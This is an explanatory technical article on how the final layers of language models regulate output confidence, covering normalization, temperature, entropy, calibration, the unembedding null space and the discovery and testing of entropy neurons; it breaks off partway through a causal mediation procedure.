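# How the final layers of language models scale output confidence

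## How a language model turns its last hidden state into probabilities

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A prediction is more confident when nearly all the probability is on one token than when it is spread over hundreds. Some components near the output change how concentrated the probabilities are while leaving the ranking of the tokens almost unchanged. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied the best-known kind, entropy neurons, in five families of open models. Most of the direct evidence on single neurons comes from models of up to about 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

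At every position in a text, a language model produces a probability for each token in its vocabulary. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with a toy vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the network gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Real vocabularies are much larger. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model often used in this research because it is small and open, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

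### From the residual stream to the logits

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two parts each. The attention part brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The other part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), is a small network that works on one position at a time. Each position has a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2. Both parts take their input from this vector and add their output back into it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls it the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

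The last thing to enter the sum, in the standard layout, is the output of the final MLP. Stolfo and colleagues write an MLP as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}x + \beta_{in}) + \beta_{out}$$

where $x$ is a normalized copy of the residual stream, the two $W$ matrices and the two $\beta$ vectors hold numbers learned in training, and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. Multiplying by $W_{in}$ produces a hidden layer, typically four times as long as the residual stream. Each entry of that hidden layer is a neuron. On the input side, a neuron measures how strongly the residual stream points in one particular direction, and $\sigma$ turns the measurement into an activation value $n_i$. On the output side, it adds $n_i$ times a fixed vector $w_{out}^{(i)}$, its own column of $W_{out}$. Training settles that vector once and for all. The text at hand only determines the multiplier,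 so a neuron in the last MLP can push the residual stream along a single line, and what varies from token to token is how hard it pushes.

Before the model can score any tokens, the finished residual stream goes through one more normalization. The textbook's chapter on architecture, *Transformers*, explains why it is there: the usual design normalizes the input to each attention and MLP part but never the stream itself, which leaves the last vector in need of a step of its own. In GPT-2 that step is LayerNorm, the method of *Layer Normalization* (2016):

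$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \frac{x - m(x)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \epsilon}} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

Here $m(x)$ is the mean of the vector's entries, $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is their variance, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a learned gain and a learned offset for each entry. Many newer models, the LLaMA family among them, use a simpler formula from Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*:

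$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)} \odot \gamma, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_j x_j^2}$$

with $d$ the length of the vector. (Implementations usually put a small $\epsilon$ under this root as well.) RMSNorm skips the subtraction of the mean, and, as *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) notes, it has no learned offset either.

The vector (5, 3, 1, −1) shows how LayerNorm and RMSNorm differ, with every gain set to 1 and every offset to 0. LayerNorm subtracts the mean, 2, to get (3, 1, −1, −3), then divides by the standard deviation, about 2.24, to get roughly (1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34). RMSNorm divides the original vector by its root mean square, 3, to get roughly (1.67, 1, 0.33, −0.33). If the original entries had averaged zero, the two results would have been identical. Zhang and Sennrich hypothesized that LayerNorm's benefit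 comes mainly from rescaling and that centering contributes little. In their tests, RMSNorm matched LayerNorm's quality and cut running time by 7% to 64%, depending on the model.

The denominator in either formula is the normalization scale, a single number that is recomputed at every token position and divides the whole vector. If every entry of the residual stream doubled, the scale would double too, and the output would stay the same apart from the effect of $\epsilon$. The overall length of the residual stream by itself therefore doesn't affect the prediction.

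What remains is a matrix multiplication and a conversion. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ has one row per vocabulary token, and the dot product of that row with the normalized vector is the token's score, or logit. In GPT-2 Small this takes 768 numbers to 50,257. (Researchers often fold the gain $\gamma$ into $W_U$ before they analyze it, which changes nothing in the output.) The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

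$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor, which cancels. Multiplying every logit by the same number does change the probabilities, because it scales the differences.

### Temperature and entropy

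The ratio between two tokens' probabilities is $e$ raised to the gap between their logits. If three candidate tokens have logits of 6, 4 and 2, the first is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as the second. Dividing all three logits by 2 shrinks the gap between the first two to 1, so the ratio falls to about 2.7. This divisor is called the temperature. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, and one below 1 sharpens it. The ranking of the tokens stays the same because dividing by a positive number preserves order.

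| Temperature | Logits after division | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 8, 4 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.0003 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 6, 4, 2 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.83 |

Jurafsky and Martin apply a wider range of temperatures to their four-word example. At temperature 0.1, the probability of the word "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.95, and at temperature 100, each of the four words has a probability of 0.25.

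Temperature is best known as a setting for text generation. A user or developer picks a value, and the software divides the network's output logits by it before sampling a token. The setting has no effect if the program always picks the top token.

The last column of the table is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. The maximum is the logarithm of the number of tokens, which is about 1.10 nats for three candidates and 10.8 for GPT-2's whole vocabulary. High entropy means low confidence, but predictions with the same top probability can have different entropies. A prediction split evenly between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats. One that puts 0.5 on one token and spreads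 the rest evenly over a thousand others has the same top probability, but its entropy is about 4.1 nats.

### Loss and calibration

During training, the model produces a distribution over the next token at each position in the text. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, $-\ln p$, averaged over positions. Gradient descent adjusts the model's weights to lower this loss. In the three-token example at temperature 1, the loss is 0.14 if the most likely token is correct and 4.14 if the least likely one is. At temperature 2, the losses are 0.41 and 2.41. Flattening the distribution raises the loss a little when the most likely token is correct and lowers it a lot when the least likely one is, so whether it reduces the average loss depends on how often the model's most likely token is correct.

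That is a question about calibration, the agreement between the probability a model gives and how often it is right. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.9 each, and 80 of them are correct. A calibrated model would have got about 90, so this one is overconfident, by a gap of 0.1. The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a survey, point out that nobody can compute the exact quantity, because it is an average over the entire distribution of possible data. In practice researchers sort a finite set of predictions into bins of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, usually with larger bins counting for more:

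$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

where bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ predictions. With only the 100 predictions above, the ECE is 0.1. Add 300 more at a confidence of 0.6, of which 180 are correct, and it drops to 0.025, even though the confident predictions are exactly as overconfident as before. A low ECE doesn't imply skill, either. A model that answers every yes-or-no question at random with a stated probability of 0.5 will score close to zero.

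Changing the temperature changes a model's confidence in its top choice but not which choice is on top, so the gap between confidence and accuracy can widen or narrow while accuracy stays the same. Temperature scaling uses this property to calibrate a finished model by fitting a single temperature. According to Yang and colleagues, modern neural networks that are badly calibrated are usually overconfident, and a temperature above 1 can reduce that overconfidence.

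### What "confidence" refers to

Papers on language models use "confidence" for at least three quantities, and a finding about one may not hold for the others. The most basic is the next-token probability that softmax produces.

A token's probability is different from the probability that an answer is correct. Asked "What is the capital of Germany?", a model might assign 0.5 to "Berlin" as the first token and 0.4 to "The", as in "The capital is Berlin". Nearly all of the uncertainty in this distribution is about phrasing. One remedy in Yang and colleagues' survey is to sample many answers, group those that mean the same thing, and measure the spread over meanings. The underlying difficulty, according to the survey, is that token probabilities reflect how plausible a continuation is under the training data, which may have little to do with the task. Token probability is closest to the probability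 of being correct when the answer is a single token from a short fixed list, such as the letter in a multiple-choice test. Much of the evidence for good calibration in language models comes from question answering of roughly this kind.

A model can also state its confidence in words ("I'm 80% sure"). Those words are sampled tokens too, and the stated figure need not match the underlying probabilities. The evidence on how far to trust such statements is mixed. Yang and colleagues cite one study of models trained on human feedback in which stated confidence was more reliable than the underlying probabilities, and another in which models such as GPT-4 stated far too much confidence.

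Components in the last layers act directly on next-token probabilities, and from here on "confidence" refers to those probabilities unless stated otherwise. Separate evidence is needed to show that these components also affect whether whole answers are right or what a model writes about its own certainty.

### Two ways of looking inside

To find out what a neuron contributes, researchers often use mean ablation: they replace its activation with its average over a sample of text and recompute the output. For a neuron in the final MLP, Stolfo and colleagues write the altered residual stream as

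$$x^{-i} = x + (\bar{n}_i - n_i)\,w_{out}^{(i)}$$

where $\bar{n}_i$ is the average activation. The neuron's typical contribution stays in the sum, so any change in the output comes from the way its activation varies with the text.

The logit lens tracks a prediction as it forms across a model's layers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as applying the model's ordinary output step, the final normalization and the unembedding matrix, to the residual stream after an intermediate layer to get a provisional prediction. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls the resulting scores "pseudo-logits" and notes that the tuned lens, a refinement that first passes the vector through a learned transformation, gives better-calibrated predictions at intermediate layers, so the plain logit lens may misstate a middle layer's confidence.

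So far, temperature has been a setting that people apply from outside the model. A component inside the model could have the same effect by scaling all the logits by a common factor, and that factor could differ at each token. Training could produce such a component, because it adjusts every weight to lower a loss that depends on how sharp the predictions are. Do models contain components whose function is to set the temperature of their own output?

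## How the final normalization can act as a temperature

The final normalization divides everything by one number, and a neuron in the last MLP can scale the logits by changing that number. It can't scale them directly, because its output vector adds a fixed pattern to the logits, and scaling would need a pattern proportional to the logits at that token. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) proposed that a few neurons in GPT-2 models scale the logits through the normalization, and compared the effect to raising the temperature by hand.

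### Splitting the residual stream in two

The derivation is simplest for RMSNorm, with the gain folded into the unembedding matrix and the tiny constant $\epsilon$ left out. Suppose the unembedding matrix $W_U$ maps some directions of the residual stream to exactly zero. Those directions form its null space. Any residual stream vector $x$ is then the sum of a part $v$ inside the null space and a part $u$ at right angles to it. Because $W_U v = 0$, and because the squared lengths of perpendicular vectors add up, the logits are

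$$z = \frac{W_U(u+v)}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)} = \frac{\sqrt{d}\;W_U u}{\sqrt{\lVert u\rVert^2+\lVert v\rVert^2}}$$

The null-space part drops out of the numerator but stays in the denominator. If $v$ changes to $v'$ while $u$ stays the same, the change divides every logit by

$$T = \frac{\sqrt{\lVert u\rVert^2+\lVert v'\rVert^2}}{\sqrt{\lVert u\rVert^2+\lVert v\rVert^2}}$$

This is a temperature, and it can differ at every token position.

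The same formula has a geometric reading. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the residual stream and $u$, and let $\hat{u}$ be $u$ rescaled to length 1. Then

$$z = \sqrt{d}\,\cos\theta\; W_U\hat{u}, \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{\lVert u\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert u\rVert^2+\lVert v\rVert^2}}$$

The direction of $u$ determines the ranking of the tokens and the relative sizes of the gaps between their logits, while the cosine determines how wide those gaps are overall. Doubling $u$ alone therefore sharpens the prediction if $v$ isn't zero, whereas doubling the whole residual stream has no effect because the angle stays the same.

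LayerNorm works the same way after subtracting the mean from $x$, except that it adds its learned offset after the division, so the offset is not scaled. In models without a final normalization, such as those in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), $v$ cannot affect the output this way.

*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) describes an experimental network that stores the length of the residual stream as a separate number and uses it as an inverse temperature at the output, so a longer stream gives a sharper prediction. A standard transformer discards the overall length, so it can get similar control only indirectly, by changing how the length divides between $u$ and $v$.

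### A worked example

Let $u$ have length 3, and let $v$ have a value of 1 along a single null direction. The residual stream's length is then $\sqrt{9+1}$, or about 3.16. Suppose the three candidate tokens have logits of 6, 4 and 2 at this point. A neuron now adds some amount along the null direction:

| Amount added | New value of $v$ | Length | Temperature | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
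| 0 | 1 | 3.16 | 1 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.44 |
| +3 | 4 | 5 | 1.58 | 0.73, 0.21, 0.06 | 0.72 |
| +10 | 11 | 11.40 | 3.61 | 0.53, 0.30, 0.17 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 0 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.88, 0.11, 0.01 | 0.41 |
| −2 | −1 | 3.16 | 1 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.44 |

Adding 3 to $v$ cuts the top token's probability from 0.87 to 0.73, and adding 10 cuts it to 0.53. A large enough addition brings the three probabilities arbitrarily close to equal. There is much less room to sharpen the prediction, because the neuron that adds −1 already cancels $v$ completely and raises the top probability only to 0.88. Subtracting more makes $v$ negative, so the length grows again, and adding −2 returns the prediction to where it began.

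So in this model, a neuron can flatten the distribution without limit but can sharpen it only until $v$ reaches zero. The lowest possible temperature is $\lVert u\rVert/\sqrt{\lVert u\rVert^2+\lVert v\rVert^2}$, which depends on how much null-space length there was to remove. If the stream had started with $v = 4$ and the same logits of 6, 4 and 2, cancelling $v$ would have lowered the temperature to 0.6 and raised the top probability from 0.87 to 0.96. A language model can therefore sharpen predictions this way only if it keeps some length in the null directions by default. If that length is spread over several null directions, a neuron that pushes along one of them can cancel only the part in that direction.

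A neuron's output can therefore lengthen or shorten the stream, depending on what the stream already contains. If the stream has the value $v$ along some direction and a neuron adds $c$, the squared length changes by $2vc + c^2$, which can be positive or negative. In a GPT-2 Medium model, Gurnee and colleagues found two neurons with nearly opposite output vectors, one that raised the normalization scale and one that lowered it. They also found cases where increasing the first neuron's activation made the prediction sharper, which they took as a hint that the mechanism might be more complicated. One possible reason is that the neuron's output cancelled part of the stream in those cases, but they didn't test this.

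### The directions that barely reach the logits

All of this assumed an exact null space. Whether a real unembedding matrix has anything like one is a question about its singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix as

$$W_U = U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions in the residual stream, 768 of them in GPT-2 Small. Each direction has a singular value, listed in $\Sigma$ from largest to smallest, and a matching column of $U$ that gives the pattern of logit changes it produces. A step of length 1 along a direction moves the logit vector by a distance equal to that direction's singular value, so a step along a direction with a singular value of zero leaves the logits unchanged.

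Before decomposing the matrix, Stolfo and colleagues fold the gain into it and centre it so that the average logit over the vocabulary is zero. Without centring, a direction could have a large singular value even if it only raised every logit by the same amount, which doesn't change the softmax output.

In GPT-2 Small, they found that the singular values fall sharply to nearly zero around index 755 of 768, and they took the bottom 12 directions as the effective null space. In LLaMA2 7B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, they took the bottom 40.

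A linear map from 768 dimensions to 50,257 doesn't have to lose any directions, because its output has more dimensions than its input. A direction is null after centring only if all 50,257 token vectors have the same dot product with it. If the entries of the matrix were independent random numbers, its smallest singular value would be about 78% of its largest, according to random-matrix theory.

Trained matrices aren't random in that simple sense. *How Does Attention Help?* (2026) examined GPT-2's token-embedding matrix, which GPT-2 also uses as its unembedding matrix, and found 10 to 30 unusually large values above a bulk that fits a random-matrix law with correlated entries. That analysis left out the final normalization's gain, so the matrix's smallest values may not match those that Stolfo and colleagues saw. Some of the drop could come from the gain, if it is close to zero for a few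 entries of the residual stream.

Whatever its source, the drop means that GPT-2 Small doesn't use about a dozen directions that could have helped it tell tokens apart. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that training preserved the drop even though it reduces the model's representational power, which would make sense if the directions had another use.

### The dropout comparison

At least part of the null space may be a side effect of dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen entries of a vector to zero at each step so that the network can't depend on any one of them. Stolfo and colleagues reasoned that a network trained this way has to store information redundantly, and that this redundancy might leave some directions of the unembedding matrix nearly empty.

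They tested this on two versions of Pythia 160M, a small open model, that differed only in whether training applied dropout to the residual stream. The version with dropout generally had lower singular values, and the gap was widest for roughly the ten smallest.

That is decent evidence that dropout can deepen the null space, at least in a model of this size, but it comes from a single pair of models and a comparison of only their singular values. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that entropy neurons are more common in models trained with dropout, though they say the result doesn't rule out such neurons in models trained without it. Counting the entropy neurons in both versions would test this suggestion directly.

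The comparison also weakens the usefulness argument. If dropout produces nearly empty directions for reasons unrelated to the neurons, the neurons may just use a space that already existed. Distinguishing these explanations would require tracking the singular values and the neurons through training to see which develop first.

### Why the null space is only "effective"

The mechanism preserves the ranking of tokens only approximately, because small singular values are still not zero, and it can fail when the top tokens are nearly tied. Suppose a push along one of the bottom directions raises the temperature as intended but also lifts the runner-up by 0.1 relative to the leading token. The top token stays the same if their logits are 6 and 4, but changes if they are 4.00 and 3.95.

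How often this matters depends on the model, and in newer models the directions with the smallest singular values seem to affect the logits more than they do in GPT-2 Small. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) examined ten open models of up to 8 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models. The singular values declined smoothly into the bottom 5%. Within that band, the average squared singular value was 31% to 41% of the average over all directions, so a step there typically moves the logits more than half as far as a step of the same size elsewhere. Only the Qwen3 models had singular values near zero, two in the 8B model and three in the 1.7B model. These came from near-zero entries in the gain of the final normalization.

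Xu then replaced the bottom 5% of the final residual stream with its average over other texts, holding the normalization scale fixed to rule out a temperature effect. The most likely token changed in 25% to 48% of documents, depending on the model. Random changes of the same length changed it in only 10% to 29% of documents, even though they moved the logits further.

The explanation is that softmax depends mostly on the gaps between a few leading candidates, while a singular value reflects all tokens in the vocabulary equally, and nearly all of them are implausible at any given point. After "She poured the milk into the", a small change in the gap between the logits of "cup" and "glass" matters more than a large change between those of two implausible words. Xu found that the bottom 5% of directions contain several times as much of the difference between the two leading candidates as expected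 by chance. Much of this comes from token frequency, because leading candidates tend to be common words, and pairs of common tokens already differ unusually much along these directions.

Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with a different test in *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*. They constructed the residual stream vector that would make a model output the overall frequencies of tokens in text, then deleted one singular direction at a time. In Qwen2.5 0.5B, Llama-3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, the logits of the 100 most frequent tokens shifted most when the deleted direction had one of the largest or smallest singular values. The test gives little evidence of how strongly real text uses those directions, because the constructed vector weights each direction in inverse proportion to its singular value, so the size of the singular value cancels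 out of the result. It does give evidence about which tokens the smallest directions affect, and this agrees with Xu's findings.

These results don't refute the temperature mechanism. Xu's band is much wider than the null space in the earlier work, with 205 directions in Llama-3.1-8B against 40 in LLaMA2 7B. Xu also replaced everything in the band, whereas a single neuron would change it along only one direction. When Xu let the scale change as well, the change in scale multiplied all logits by a common factor, much as a temperature does, but the band still had an excess effect that this factor couldn't explain. The bottom directions can evidently affect a prediction both through the scale and through the logits themselves. How cleanly a neuron separates the two effects has to be measured for each neuron.

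### Another use of the same directions

The bottom directions also serve a purpose well before the final normalization. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) studied them in the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of LLaMA2 and called the bottom 5% the "dark" subspace, by analogy with dark matter. The experiments suggested that this subspace is involved in attention sinks. The initial guess had been that a model might use it to carry long-range information without disturbing the next prediction.

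An attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, has to distribute a total weight of 1 over the current and earlier tokens, even when none of them is relevant. Heads often place the unneeded weight on the first token, called the sink. This is harmless if what the head copies from that token has almost no effect on the next prediction, which the head can achieve by writing to directions that barely affect the logits.

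Cancedda traced the sink in LLaMA2 13B to the MLP in layer 3. At the first token, this MLP adds a very long vector that lies almost entirely in the dark subspace. The vector stays in the residual stream until the last few layers replace it with the model's prediction.

Deleting the dark part of the residual stream after an early layer raised the loss considerably. To test whether the sink was the cause, Cancedda replaced the dark part at each position in one text with the dark part at the same position in another. Because every text starts with the same special marker, this left the dark part unchanged at the first token but altered it at the others. The large increase in loss disappeared. It came back when Cancedda deleted the dark part at the first token only. Removing a different 25% of the singular directions after layer 12, while leaving the dark subspace intact, raised the loss only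 from 2.47 to 2.74.

This is strong evidence for LLaMA2, though it comes from only 405 prompts and from models without instruction tuning. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) gives a compatible account of attention sinks, tracing them to one layer that abruptly amplifies the first token. Weakening that amplification reduced the sinks but did not remove them.

Attention sinks and temperature control can share the same directions because they operate at different token positions and layers. The sink signal is mainly at the first token and affects attention heads in the middle of the network, while temperature control matters only at the end of the network, at whichever position is about to produce a prediction. However, any length that other uses leave in these directions would still count toward the normalization scale.

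In Cancedda's measurements of LLaMA2 13B, the dark part, averaged over tokens, stayed below 0.75 times the length of the rest. If the ratio were roughly 0.75 at the output, and if the whole dark subspace acted as a null space, removing the dark part would lower the temperature only to about 0.8.

A later study found signs of both uses in a single model, Gemma 2 2B. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks residual stream vectors into combinations of learned directions. About 0.4% of these directions aligned noticeably with the ten smallest singular directions of the unembedding matrix. One opposing pair among them closely tracked the entropy of the output. Removing the pair's signal lowered the entropy, and this effect shrank substantially when the researchers froze the normalization scale, as it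 should if the signal works as a temperature. Other directions in the group had almost no effect on entropy, and Sun and colleagues speculate that some of these carry the attention-sink signal instead.

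## How entropy neurons are found and tested

Researchers found these neurons before anyone had linked them to confidence. In *VISIT*, Katz and Belinkov (2023) built a tool that draws a model's computation on a single prompt as a graph of its most active parts. In graphs of GPT-2 Medium, they noticed that a few MLP neurons seemed to be active all the time. They checked this on 100 factual prompts such as "The capital of Norway is". In each of the last six layers, at least one of the layer's 4,096 neurons ranked among the 100 most active more than 85% of the time.

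These neurons had exceptionally long output vectors, yet under the logit lens the vectors hardly favoured any tokens, giving flatter distributions than those of other neurons. In each layer, at least one of these neurons favoured function words, which can't correctly complete such a prompt. Katz and Belinkov guessed that the neurons might act as regularization or as a bias, a constant added to the residual stream whatever the text, but they ran no interventions to check. Their guess also differs from the later explanation, because a neuron that adds the same amount at every token can't adjust confidence to the text.

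### A long vector with almost no effect on the logits

Gurnee and colleagues started from the weights instead. They studied copies of GPT-2 retrained from different random starting weights, and in one copy of GPT-2 Medium they examined the neurons with the largest norms (a norm is the length of a vector). Most were fairly uninteresting and responded mainly to the marker at the start of a text. The exception was neuron 945 in layer 23 (L23.945), which is the last layer because the count starts at zero. It had the 15th largest norm of the model's 98,304 neurons. Its output vector changed every token's logit by nearly the same amount, more evenly than any other neuron in the model, and a change shared by all tokens does not affect the output of softmax.

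A neuron in the last MLP has no later layers to influence, so if it barely changes the logits directly, it can affect the output only through the final normalization. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues fixed the activation of one such neuron, L23.945, at increasing values and did the same with 20 random neurons from the last two layers. As the activation of L23.945 rose, the normalization scale and the entropy both rose steeply, while the rank of the true next token stayed mostly the same. The loss rose if the model had initially been underconfident and fell if it had been overconfident.

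The comparison with random neurons was fairly easy to pass because the random set excluded neurons with norms in the top tenth or logit variances in the bottom tenth, and a long vector will raise the scale almost whichever way it points. The steady rank is better evidence, since a vector of that length aimed at particular tokens would have changed the order of the candidates.

The opposing neuron mentioned in the previous section is L22.2882, one layer earlier. Its output vector has a cosine of −0.886 with that of L23.945, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. Fixing L22.2882's activation at higher values lowered both the average entropy and the scale. Gurnee and colleagues found a more extreme pair in a copy of GPT-2 Small.

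The drop in scale is a sign that this model keeps spare length along the entropy neuron's direction, as sharpening requires. L22.2882 can't cancel all of it, because the two vectors aren't exactly opposite. If the stream's spare length all lies along the direction of L23.945, a push with a cosine of −0.886 can remove at most 54% of it before the sideways part of the push starts to add more than the rest takes away. (L22.2882 could also act in part by changing what the last layer does, which the experiment didn't separate out.)

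A pair of neurons also makes sense in GPT-2 because its activation function, GELU, never falls below about −0.17, so each neuron can push strongly in only one direction along its vector. Llama and Mistral models use gated activations that can take large values of either sign, so one neuron could in principle push strongly in both directions.

These experiments do not show how the model uses the neurons on ordinary text, as Gurnee and colleagues noted. Fixing a neuron's activation shows what the neuron can do, including at values it may rarely reach on its own.

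### Why length suggests usefulness

The search began with large weights because of weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In its simplest form, the update to a neuron's output vector $w$ is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\nabla L - \eta\lambda w$$

where $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay. If the loss doesn't depend on $w$, the gradient is zero and the vector just shrinks. With $\eta\lambda = 0.00006$, for example, it halves about every 11,500 steps. It can stay long only if the gradient keeps pushing it back out. When the two forces balance, $\nabla L = -\lambda w$, and therefore

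$$w\cdot\nabla L = -\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The left side is the rate at which the loss changes as the vector grows in proportion to its current length. Making the vector 1% longer would lower the loss by about $0.01\,\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$, so for a vector twice as long to keep its length, the same 1% increase must lower the loss by four times as much. Optimizers for language models rescale the gradient, which changes the exact balance, but a long vector still shrinks unless the gradient consistently pushes it to grow.

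A long vector is a reason to think the neuron is useful for something, but it doesn't show what, because neurons that respond to the start of a text have long vectors too.

Geometry gives a second reason to expect long vectors. Suppose the residual stream has length 100 and no component along some null direction. Adding 10 along that direction lengthens the stream only to 100.5, while adding 50 lengthens it to 111.8, so a neuron needs a strong push to change the scale noticeably. The same push has a larger effect if the stream already extends along that direction. If 50 units of a stream of length 100 point that way, adding another 10 brings the length to 105.4, more than ten times the change in the first case.

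A high norm isn't strictly necessary. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) dropped it as a criterion in *Context Copying Modulation* after finding neurons in Llama-3-8B that lacked a high norm but otherwise fit the description.

### Two measures computed from the weights

LogitVar measures how unevenly a neuron's output vector affects the scores of different tokens. In the form that Stolfo and colleagues used, following the earlier heuristic, it is

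$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(w_{out}) = \mathrm{Var}_t\left(\frac{w_U^{(t)}\cdot w_{out}}{\lVert w_U^{(t)}\rVert\,\lVert w_{out}\rVert}\right)$$

where $w_U^{(t)}$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for token $t$. The fraction is the cosine between the neuron's vector and that row, and the variance runs over the whole vocabulary. A neuron that promotes years, say, has clearly positive cosines with tokens like "1970" and different ones with the rest, which raises the variance. For scale, an output vector pointing in a random direction in GPT-2 Small would have a LogitVar of roughly 1/768, or 0.0013, and an entropy neuron should come out well below that.

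The formula divides out the norm of the output vector, so LogitVar depends only on the vector's direction. Stolfo and colleagues therefore looked for neurons with both low LogitVar and a high norm, and selected six of the 3,072 neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small.

The other measure, $\rho$, uses the effective null space from the previous section. If the columns of $V_0$ are the bottom $k$ singular directions of the unembedding matrix, then

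$$\rho_i = \frac{\lVert V_0^{\top} w_{out}^{(i)}\rVert}{\lVert w_{out}^{(i)}\rVert}$$

$\rho$ is the length of the part of the output vector inside the null space, divided by the vector's full length. It ranges from 0 to 1. A random vector would have a $\rho$ of about $\sqrt{k/d}$, where $k$ is the dimension of the null space and $d$ is the length of the output vector's list of entries. This is 0.125 for GPT-2 Small with $k = 12$ and 0.10 for LLaMA2 7B with $k = 40$.

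Even when $\rho$ is high, a sizeable part of a neuron's output vector can lie outside the null space, because the squared lengths of the components inside and outside it add up to the squared length of the whole vector. The outside component is 44% as long as the whole vector when $\rho$ is 0.9, and 14% as long when $\rho$ is 0.99. If the output vector is very long, even that 14% may change the logits appreciably.

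LogitVar and $\rho$ are closely related. With a centred unembedding matrix, the variance of the logit changes that an output vector $w$ produces is

$$\mathrm{Var}_t\bigl(w_U^{(t)}\cdot w\bigr) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{V}|}\sum_j s_j^2\,(v_j\cdot w)^2$$

where $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the size of the vocabulary, $v_j$ are the singular directions and $s_j$ their singular values. A vector made up of directions with tiny singular values must therefore have a small variance. (LogitVar also divides by the length of each token's row, so the match is approximate.) The practical difference is that LogitVar gives every direction a weight according to its singular value, whereas $\rho$ draws a line after the bottom $k$ and treats everything below it alike.

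Researchers have chosen different cutoffs. For GPT-2, Stolfo and colleagues used 12 directions, while Tighidet and colleagues used 40. The larger number raises the $\rho$ of a random vector from 0.125 to 0.23, so values of $\rho$ from different papers aren't comparable without some adjustment.

Both measures also have the weakness of treating all tokens as equally important. Xu found that the bottom directions carry much of the difference between the two leading candidates, so a neuron could pass both screens and still affect which token comes first. Determining how a given neuron acts requires an experiment on text.

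### Freezing the normalization scale

Stolfo and colleagues ran that experiment with causal mediation analysis, a method for separating the part of an effect that passes through some intermediate quantity from the part that doesn't. The intermediate quantity here is the normalization scale. For one neuron in the last MLP, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on ordinary text and record the final residual stream $x$ and the loss at every token.
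2. Replace the neuron's activation with its average, which gives the altered stream $x^{-i}$, and let the final normalization compute a new scale. The absolute change in loss, averaged over tokens, is the total effect, or TE.
3. Make the same replacement, but divide by the scale from step 1. The average absolute change in loss is now the direct effect, or DE.
4. Compute $1 - \mathrm{DE}/\mathrm{TE}$, the fraction of the effect that depends on the change in scale.

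In a model with LayerNorm, the frozen version in step 3 takes the numerator from the altered stream and the denominator from the original one:

$$\frac{x^{-i} - m(x^{-i})}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x)+\epsilon}}\odot\gamma + \beta$$

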